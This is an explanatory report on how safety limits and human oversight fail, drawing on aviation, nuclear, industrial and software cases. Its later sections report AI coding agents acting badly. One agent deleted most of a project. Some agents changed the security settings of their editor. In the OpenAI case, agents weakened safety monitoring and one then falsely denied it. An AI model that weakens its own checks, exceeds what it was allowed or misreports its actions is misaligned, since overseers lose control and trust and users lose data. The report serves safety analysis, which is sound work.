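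That figure has to cover the equipment as well as the operator. If the alarm's sensor fails one time in 100 and the valve fails two times in 100, the operator can fail only about seven times in 100 before the total exceeds 0.1. Proving that operators do better is also hard, because an engineer would need about 300 realistic drills without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.01. Most alarms also run on the plant's ordinary control system, and the international standard for process-plant safety systems lets engineers claim at most about a tenfold reduction in risk for any safeguard that runs on that system.

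Even a failure probability of 0.1 is justified only under certain conditions. One is that the alarm, like a trip, must not share a sensor with the controller whose failure it reports.

The operator also needs enough time. Suppose the alarm sounds 30 minutes before the tank overflows. An operator who takes 3 minutes to notice it, 10 to find the cause and 10 to walk to the valve and close it has 7 minutes to spare. If the tank filled twice as fast, it would overflow before the operator reached the valve. Many companies don't count an operator's response as a safeguard if it has to happen within about 10 minutes.

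The alarm has to be clear and easy to distinguish from others. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. The operator also needs a written procedure for responding, regular practice and the authority to stop production without asking a manager.

### Überlingen

Two safeguards can also give a trained crew opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which detects nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft come too close, their units coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call these instructions resolution advisories.

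BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issued "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, and both crews began to descend |
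| 29 | The controller repeated the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issued "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when they could see it on their left.

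The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had flown against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed the rules for TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the management of the Swiss air traffic company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

Some guidance on such conflicts already existed. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2002) reminded governments that its 1997 training guidance had advised pilots to follow TCAS over a controller. ICAO's rules also barred controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path after its pilot had reported a TCAS advisory, but this rule did not apply at Überlingen because the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs.

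In January 2001, the same kind of conflict had almost caused a collision over Japan. FlightGlobal reports that the two jets missed each other by about 10 metres after their pilots saw each other and manoeuvred violently at the last second. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) cites the Japanese investigation as the reason for reviewing the rules.

ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). The amended procedures say pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller orders something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They make an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and give priority to warnings about stalls, windshear and the ground.

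The rule exists because a controller may not know about the advisory, while the two TCAS units have already coordinated their instructions. A crew that does the opposite of its advisory may fly into the other aircraft's escape path. The rule also spares pilots from having to decide which instruction to follow with 36 seconds left. According to FlightGlobal, BFU's recommendations included sending advisories to the controller automatically, so a busy crew would not have to report them.

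### How well pilots follow collision warnings

Many pilots still respond late or too weakly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories lasting at least eight seconds each, using a year of radar data from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It scored the pilots' responses in two ways. One compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required. The other allowed five seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic time for the aircraft to change speed.

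| Response after eight seconds | Strict scoring | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

In a typical "opposite" response under strict scoring, TCAS had instructed a fast-climbing aircraft to level off, and it was still climbing eight seconds later. Most of these responses were therefore unlike the one at Überlingen, and the more lenient score is a better measure of disobedience. Even under the lenient scoring, pilots correctly followed only 30% of instructions to climb and 34% of instructions to descend.

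Following an advisory seems to increase the vertical distance between aircraft. In close encounters where pilots were told to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when the pilots followed the instruction and 60 feet apart when they did the opposite. These averages are only a rough indication because they come from four and two cases, respectively.

In EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots, respondents reported that 15% of advisories were not followed. The most common reason was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Ignoring an advisory for this reason can be a mistake, because the aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that triggered it, especially at night.

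TCAS prevents accidents despite these weak responses. According to AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, two passenger aircraft came within seconds of colliding over Atlanta's airport in summer 2026 before their crews followed TCAS instructions. The article promotes a newer traffic display, but it does not dispute that TCAS worked. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add compliance measures to its data dashboard in 2025 to help airlines monitor their own pilots. These measures would use the more lenient scoring.

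### Unstable approaches

When a landing approach goes wrong, pilots have more time to decide, but they follow the rule much less often. An approach is stable if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, airline rules normally require the crew to go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. The Flight Safety Foundation also cites separate studies by Airbus and the FAA that found similarly low rates.

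Each crew has an understandable reason to continue, because nearly all of these landings end safely, while a go-around burns fuel, takes time and carries its own risks. As with rare false invoices, people repeatedly find that the check was unnecessary.

Better compliance could still prevent many accidents. Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports that, in a study of 16 years of accidents, a decision to go around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, where an aircraft leaves the runway. But just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, with problems arising only during the landing. Obeying the approach rule would not have prevented these, so crews also need to be ready to go around at the last moment.

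A rule that crews break 97% of the time provides little protection. Airlines could use flight data to find out which kinds of instability lead to accidents, narrow the rule to those, and follow up every breach.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned down the emergency cooling that their reactor needed. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators had stopped, and the reactor had shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

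Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure. As water boiled elsewhere in the system, steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, raising its level. The operators' training had stressed not letting this tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps within about five minutes. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off.

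The leak continued for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators at Three Mile Island were following their training, which did not fit this accident. They had not been taught the lesson of a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake after a similar valve stuck open. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power and its operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged.

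US plants then rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they knew the cause. Engineers could work out the hardest diagnosis in advance, so crews did not have to do it during an emergency. The plants also installed instruments that show how close the cooling water is to boiling, and expanded simulator training.

### Air France 447

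An automated system can also return control to a crew that has had no time to prepare. Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. Neither had trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The pilots only needed to keep the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady, but the one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, although valid airspeed readings had returned within about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

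The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the reading and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators studied 13 similar losses of airspeed readings in which the crews kept control. The fault therefore did not make the crash inevitable. Those crews also often departed from the written procedure, so the problem was not limited to the two pilots on flight 447.

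### Emergencies that automation could not handle

In other emergencies, people have saved a system in ways its designers had not anticipated. On 4 November 2010, an engine disc burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, minutes after it left Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and braking systems.

The aircraft's computers produced so many fault messages and checklists that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. The crew used their own judgement about which instructions to follow. For example, when the computers suggested moving fuel through damaged pipes, they decided not to. When the landing software could not calculate a safe stopping distance, they changed the inputs, and it then calculated that the aircraft could just stop within the length of the runway. Before the approach, they also tested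 how the aircraft handled. It stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

The circumstances were unusually favourable. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three, because two senior captains were on board for a check flight, and the crew had almost two hours before landing. The flight control computers also kept working well enough to help them fly the damaged aircraft.

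In 1989, an engine failure on United Airlines flight 232 disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the pilots lost their normal flight controls. With help from an off-duty instructor, they steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing in Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The NTSB concluded that pilots could not practically train for such a landing.

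The 2011 tsunami knocked out cooling at three of the four reactors at the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan. About 200 workers laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in about a day to bring power to the pumps, a repair no automatic system could have made, and the plant avoided a meltdown.

Such cases are famous because their outcomes were remarkable, so they can't show how often people succeed. But all three crews faced damage that no designer had planned for, and had at least 40 minutes to improvise. A person is much less likely to save a system when they have to take the right action within seconds.

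### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and the least practice at them. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are poorly suited to the first of these tasks because they struggle to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also can't check every decision a computer makes if it uses more information or works faster than they can. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but someone must still notice if the alarm itself fails.

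Taking over from an automated system is difficult because manual skills fade without use. Operators also need to understand the current state of the process, and they build up that understanding by controlling it. They usually take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

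Air France 447 fits this argument closely, but unstable approaches do not, because pilots land regularly and usually know how to go around. Three Mile Island fits only partly, since practice would not have helped much if it had reinforced the same mistaken idea about the pressuriser.

Even if the argument is right, more automation can be safer. Suppose a fleet's crews have to take over 100 times a year and fail 1% of the time, which gives one failure a year. If better automation reduces this to one takeover a year, but lack of practice raises the failure rate to 10%, the fleet has one failure every 10 years. In this example, better automation reduces the total risk unless it makes each takeover at least 100 times more likely to fail.

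### Training, better displays and automatic responses

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested three ways to improve pilots' responses. Pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory's duration, but followed it fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved responses, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. An automatic response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

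The training result agrees with EUROCONTROL's survey, which found that regular simulator sessions make pilots less likely to ignore an advisory if the scenarios are realistic and unannounced. Surprise matters because a pilot who expects an emergency has already partly recognised it, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to recognise the problem before they could use any procedure for it.

Improving a display helps more when it gives people information they lack. The traffic display already showed pilots where the other aircraft was, so a new version may have added little. At Three Mile Island, a direct indication that the relief valve was open could have changed what the operators did.

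Automation can also act first and then inform the crew, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. ICAO's standard gives pilots five seconds to respond to a first TCAS advisory, and about half that when TCAS reverses its instruction. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre, or guides pilots who are flying by hand. Another function reduces unnecessary advisories, which should help keep pilots from dismissing real ones.

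Automatic action works best when the correct response is known and a person would have too little time to work it out. But the crew must know what the automation is doing and how to override it. Boeing's MCAS also acted automatically, and Boeing had not told pilots about it before the Lion Air crash. Pilots who rely on an automatic TCAS response will get less practice flying the manoeuvre manually, so their simulator training should include cases where the automatic response fails.

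## How constraints are bypassed, disabled or left to decay

A built-in limit acts without anyone's judgement, but people still have to design it, maintain it, set its thresholds and leave it switched on. Chernobyl's operators had blocked one of the reactor's automatic shutdowns before their test, and the shutdown breakers at the Salem nuclear plant jammed after poor maintenance. Limits are also lost when engineers leave them out of a redesigned product, workers disable them because they are inconvenient, or attackers tamper with them.

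### Therac-25: interlocks lost in a redesign

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only 11 of the machines were in use.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation.

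The earlier Therac-20 had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for many of these protections and did not duplicate all the old hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. In it, AECL estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but did not justify the figure.

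In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If an operator edited the entry during that time, the turntable could move to match the new mode while the beam kept settings from the old one. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, and both men died.

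The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. Leveson and Turner report that, after the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist traced these failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam from coming on.

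This is close to a natural experiment, since the same error was a nuisance on the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks, and lethal on the Therac-25, which lacked them. The interlocks had also hidden the error. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the new machine, but that software's good record had depended partly on the missing hardware.

AECL had a chance to restore some of the protection after the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario. It modified the turntable's position switches and software and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. A consultant and the Canadian regulator asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not fit one at the time. Four more overdoses followed. Hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, discounted their suspicions about the first of these partly because of AECL's claim. In 1987, AECL announced a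 hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse of dangerously high radiation, whatever the software did.

Leveson and Turner recommend that engineers record the reasons for their design decisions so that nobody later undoes a protection by accident. A record would have helped AECL less, because it knew it was replacing hardware protections with software. AECL also needed evidence that the software could do the same job.

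### Buncefield: a gauge that stuck and a switch that could not work

Two safeguards against overfilling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had stopped working properly well before the night they were needed. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators that jointly oversee major-hazard sites), explains how this happened.

Tank 912 had a gauge that showed the fuel level in the control room and set off three alarms as the level rose. A separate high-level switch was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. All three alarms relied on the gauge, so none sounded. The high-level switch did not work either. Petrol was overflowing by 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 6:01.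 The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a weekday.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, or called in the maintenance contractor. They sometimes logged the fault, but none of the 14 failures reached the electronic defect log. The operations manager therefore did not know how often the gauge failed, and nobody found out why it kept sticking.

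The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after each test. The manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering and did not fit it. After testing the switch, they left the lever either in the position that disabled it or free to fall into that position.

Each safeguard made the weakness of the other more dangerous, but nobody looked at the two together. Staff had also become used to operating without the switch. In April 2004, they knew that Tank 912's previous switch was broken, yet they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived in July. A neighbouring tank had gone without a switch for at least nine months. The control screen displayed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, but several supervisors believed it worked.

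### Machine guards that workers defeat

Workers also disable safeguards on purpose. Many factory machines have a guard door with an interlock that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker who wants to reach in or see better can make the interlock register an open door as closed.

The best-known figures come from the German statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now called DGUV. In 2004, their researchers gave a short questionnaire to 940 people connected with metalworking companies, about 65% of them safety inspectors or safety specialists. According to DGUV's 2006 report, respondents estimated on average that just under 37% of protective devices on machines were permanently or temporarily defeated. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third. These figures are all opinions, and nobody counted the devices. A later DGUV press text wrongly applies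 the 37% to machines instead of protective devices.

DGUV repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with different questions. Its *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* covers 839 respondents from many industries. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) is the source for the earlier survey's split between temporary and permanent defeat.

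| | 2004 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Metalworking | Many |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | Just under 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total does not show that the problem has shrunk. In the new survey, respondents from wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier survey, estimated that 39.6% of machines had defeated safeguards. Even these two figures are not directly comparable, because a machine can have several protective devices. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the past ten years. However, DGUV recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in safety.

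In the 2004 survey, 43% of the reasons people gave were about time: working faster (22%), pressure to perform (14%) and raising output (7%). According to a chart in Apfeld's *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a German engineering article on preventing tampering, convenience accounted for about 15%, poor ergonomics for 11%, and ignorance or underestimation of the danger for about 11%. The last figure suggests that warning workers about the risk would remove only a small part of the motive. However, most respondents were safety professionals describing other people's behaviour.

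For one study, inspectors examined 202 defeated safeguards in factories and questioned the operators where possible. Many of the machines were modern, but most had no safe mode for jobs such as setting up a tool or clearing a jam, so operators had to defeat the guard to do the work. Operators rated the danger lower than the inspectors did.

Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in their company where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards, but the number is uncertain because accident statistics do not record defeating as a cause. Apfeld adds that, after some accidents, investigators have found brand-new interlock switches on machines covered in dirt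 and rust.

### Triton: an attack on the safeguard itself

In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers shut down the process when it becomes dangerous. Their malware, which security researchers named Triton, could change the controllers' programs over the plant's network. An attacker could have used it to switch off the protection unnoticed and then caused an accident through the ordinary control system.

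The plant had no accident. Some of the controllers detected an error in their own operation and shut down part of the process, which led investigators to the malware. The shutdown would at first have looked like a spurious trip to the operators, which is a good reason to investigate every trip without an obvious cause.

Each controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. This setting is convenient for engineers who update the programs often, but it also meant that an intruder could change them from another country instead of having to visit the plant. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute with taking part in the attack.

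### AI agents whose users remove the limits

Users of coding agents behave much like the machine operators in the German surveys. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing it to run some shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% had rules allowing every command, and another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule.

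Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Some of these users may have worked in a sealed environment where this did little harm. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly, but these figures are counts of what users did, so they are stronger evidence than the German estimates.

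Zhong and colleagues found cases where such choices caused damage. In 80 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files, automatic approval contributed to the problem. One user turned off an agent's delete protection so it could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often automatic approval is harmless.

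Agents can also weaken their own limits. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having weakened it.

### From false alarms to bypassing

People learn to work around a safeguard that often interrupts their work for no good reason. On the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, for example, error messages were hard to understand, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. For many faults, the machine only paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times in a row.

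The Tyler operator saw such a pause after the first overdose. The screen showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed the key and the machine fired again. She had been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The Canadian regulator had already asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment instead of pausing it, but AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three.

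Nearly every earlier press of that key had been harmless. Propping open an interlock also usually hurts nobody, and it gets the job done faster. Colleagues copy the shortcut, managers come to rely on the higher output, and restoring the safeguard starts to look like a loss of productivity.

A small amount of bypassing can cancel out a great deal of engineering. If a trip is bypassed for a fraction f of the time, and otherwise has a probability of failure on demand PFD, its overall chance of failing is:

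f + (1 − f) × PFD

A trip with a PFD of 0.01 becomes about twice as likely to fail if someone switches it off for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time. This estimate assumes that emergencies are equally likely at any time. They may be more likely during a bypass, since respondents to the newer German survey said workers most often defeat safeguards for troubleshooting, setting up and repair.

A stricter limit can therefore protect less than a looser one. Suppose the company could set its invoice agent's freeze at a low threshold that misses 1% of frauds or a higher one that misses 5%. If the low threshold causes so many false alarms that staff switch the freeze off 10% of the time, it will miss about 11% of frauds, compared with 5% at the higher threshold if staff leave the freeze on.

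### Proof tests that leave the safeguard working

Testing a safeguard more often does not help if the test leaves it disabled, as happened at Buncefield. If a share p of tests leaves the safeguard disabled until the next test, the chance that it fails when needed rises by about p, however short the interval between tests.

Suppose a safety trip is tested yearly and hidden faults give it a failure probability of 0.01. If one test in 20 also leaves the trip disabled until the next test, the total is about 0.06. Monthly tests would reduce this only to about 0.05. Having a second person confirm after each test that the trip is back in service would reduce it much further.

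A designer can also make the error harder to commit or easier to notice. A test lever that springs back to its working position needs no padlock to hold it there, and a switch can alert the control room when test mode has disabled it. The Competent Authority concluded that a rigorous design review could have removed the fault in Buncefield's switch early.

Some faults show up in ordinary data, without a test. Tank 912's gauge showed the same level for two and a half hours while fuel flowed in. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. The invoice agent's freeze could have a similar check that compares its count of payments with the bank's statement and stops the agent if they differ.

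### Bypasses that expire

Staff sometimes have a good reason to bypass a safeguard, for example to repair a sensor. A ban would only push them to do it secretly. In a managed bypass, the worker states the reason and which safeguard will be out of service. Someone who is not under pressure to finish the job approves the bypass, and another protection takes over while the safeguard is off. The control room displays the bypass, which ends automatically at a set time.

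The time limit matters because a bypass made for one rare task can easily be left in place afterwards, as DGUV also notes. Ten bypasses of eight hours each would disable a trip for about 1% of the year. A single forgotten bypass that is discovered only at the yearly test would disable it for six months on average.

Suppose several new contractors will invoice the company on the same day, and their genuine invoices will exceed the $50,000 limit on payments to new suppliers. The finance director could raise the limit to $90,000 until six o'clock that evening, for those contractors only, after someone phones each of them. The clerk who processes the invoices should not be able to make this change. If the company needs such an exception every week, the limit is probably wrong.

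A log helps only if people use it. Buncefield had an electronic defect log that supervisors did not use properly, and independent auditors had examined the site's management systems. The evidence for managed bypasses comes mostly from accidents where they were missing, and from calculations of how long systems run unprotected. This evidence is a reasonable basis for adopting them, but it does not show how many accidents they prevent.

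### Keeping the limit out of reach

The people and programs that a limit restricts should not be able to change it. At Buncefield, all control room staff could alter the gauge's alarm settings, although there is no sign that this contributed to the accident. DGUV's 2006 recommendations include having a machine's controller monitor the machine's interlocks, which makes tampering harder as long as operators cannot access that part of the program.

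Software agents often have access to the files that define their restrictions. Zhong and colleagues cite reports of coding agents changing the security settings of the editor they were running in. Version control, which programmers use to recover earlier versions of their work, usually stores the history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, so it offers less protection than it seems to.

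Claude Code's automated check ignores a user's broadest permission rules because they would let commands skip the check. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. This protects users from a rule they wrote months ago and have forgotten, but it doesn't stop them from deliberately turning the check off. An employer that wants to prevent users from turning it off has to control the setting.

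Separation can delay legitimate jobs, because the person who can change a limit may be unavailable when a job needs it changed. The company can reduce this problem by letting anyone tighten a limit immediately while requiring a second person to loosen it.

### Guards that do not slow the job

The most direct way to reduce bypassing is to remove the reason for it. For example, a machine can have a setup mode that lets the operator work with the guard open, with the machine moving slowly and only while the operator holds down a button. Apfeld notes that the components for this were already on the market, so technical limits are unlikely to explain why some machines lack such a mode. Lüken and colleagues recommend consulting operators before buying a machine, because a poor choice can leave them with an obstructive guard for decades.

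The newer German survey offers some support. Of its respondents, 14.9% thought that workers frequently or permanently defeated protective devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to protective devices getting in the way less. But light barriers may also be harder to defeat, or more common on machines that need less attention, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

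There is similar evidence from software. Zhong and colleagues' file system, which holds an agent's changes for the user to review, interrupts the work only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive that no rule covers yet. Users got fewer prompts on routine tasks, but the test was too short to show whether people would keep the system on for months. According to Anthropic, the payroll software company Gusto adopted Claude Code's automated check because prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permissions altogether.

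Managers still need to object when someone defeats a safeguard, even if machines are better designed. In companies where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents to the newer German survey estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Accidents from defeated safeguards were about twice as common in those companies, at 36.8% against 17.9%. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because small companies were both more tolerant and less likely to consider the problem when they bought machines. Respondents ranked a clear commitment from management as the second most helpful measure, after safeguards that can distinguish a person from a machine part or detect tampering.

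## Combining safeguards and choosing among them

Any safeguard can fail, so operators of dangerous plants usually rely on several at once. The process industries estimate the combined protection with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard, or layer, that could stop it:

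frequency of harm = frequency of the starting event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

If a controller fails once in 10 years, and of the two layers behind it one fails one time in 10 and the other one time in 100, harm occurs about once in 10,000 years. Multiplying these figures is valid only if the layers fail independently.

### Overfilling a petrol tank

After the Buncefield explosion, a task group of British regulators and fuel companies published a worked example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In the 2007 example, a depot fills Tank A with petrol once a week, and three kinds of event could make the tank overflow.

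| Starting event | Basis of the estimate | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| An operator overestimates the free space in the tank | 52 deliveries, an error in 1 of 100, and later checks that miss 1 error in 10 | 0.052 |
| Someone opens the wrong valve, so another tank's delivery goes into Tank A | 104 deliveries, an error in 1 of 1,000, a cross-check that misses 1 in 10, and a 1 in 2 chance that Tank A is already nearly full | 0.0052 |
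| The level gauge fails and nobody notices | A study of the site's own failure data | 0.0006 |

The depot has two layers of protection. The first is the gauge's alarms and the operator who responds to them, which together fail one time in 10. The second is a separate float switch with its own alarm. The alarm fails 0.7% of the time, and nobody responds to it 1% of the time, so this layer's PFD is about 0.017.

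Both layers can stop the first two kinds of event. If the gauge has failed, its alarms will not sound, so the analyst counts only the float switch. Adding the three results gives one overflow in about 9,300 years.

Most overflows would not kill anyone. The example assumes a 40% chance that nobody notices the overflow in time, a 30% chance that the vapour ignites, a 5% chance that people are nearby, and an 80% chance that the explosion kills them. Multiplying the overflow rate by these probabilities gives one fatal explosion in about 2 million years, compared with a target of one in 1 million years.

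That result depends on what happens after the petrol escapes, because the last four assumptions reduce the estimate about 200-fold. It also assumes that the two layers are independent, although both need an operator to respond. The task group warned that a major distraction on the site could defeat both. Suppose that whenever operators fail to respond to the second alarm, the same distraction has also made them miss the first. The chance of both layers failing then rises from 0.0017 to about 0.011, and a fatal explosion would happen about once in 340,000 years, three times as often as the target allows.

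### What counts as a layer

The 2009 edition of HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires every layer of protection to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A level sensor isn't a layer by itself, because it can't close a valve. A written procedure isn't one either, though it can make a layer more reliable. An auditable layer needs regular tests that would reveal any decline in the performance of its people or equipment.

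The 2009 edition is especially cautious about cross-checks. If the first operator tells the checker which valve to inspect, the checker may confirm that the wrong valve is closed. If finishing a task prompts the check, nobody will check a task that the operator forgot. Analysts therefore cannot count a check unless they have a good explanation of how the checker could see an error that the first operator missed.

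Real analyses often don't fully follow these rules. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies that fuel depots had submitted to HSE. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and often two layers appeared to share a level sensor or a controller. Some counted low staffing more than once, as a reason few people would be nearby and again as a reason few would die. Only one tested how much its conclusion depended on an assumption.

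The estimates of how often a serious accident would happen without the alarms and trips ranged from once in 26 years to once in about 5 million years. The depots and their fuels differed, but Chambers and colleagues also found that most of the studies used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. Still, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better safety system, so poor data did not usually lead to complacent advice. Listing every part in each layer can also reveal a sensor that layers share, even when the failure rates are guesses.

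### Two checks on the same commands

Analysts rarely have data on how often two safeguards fail together. Anthropic published such data from an experiment in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command that the company's automated check also judged.

| | Check blocked the command | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
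| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

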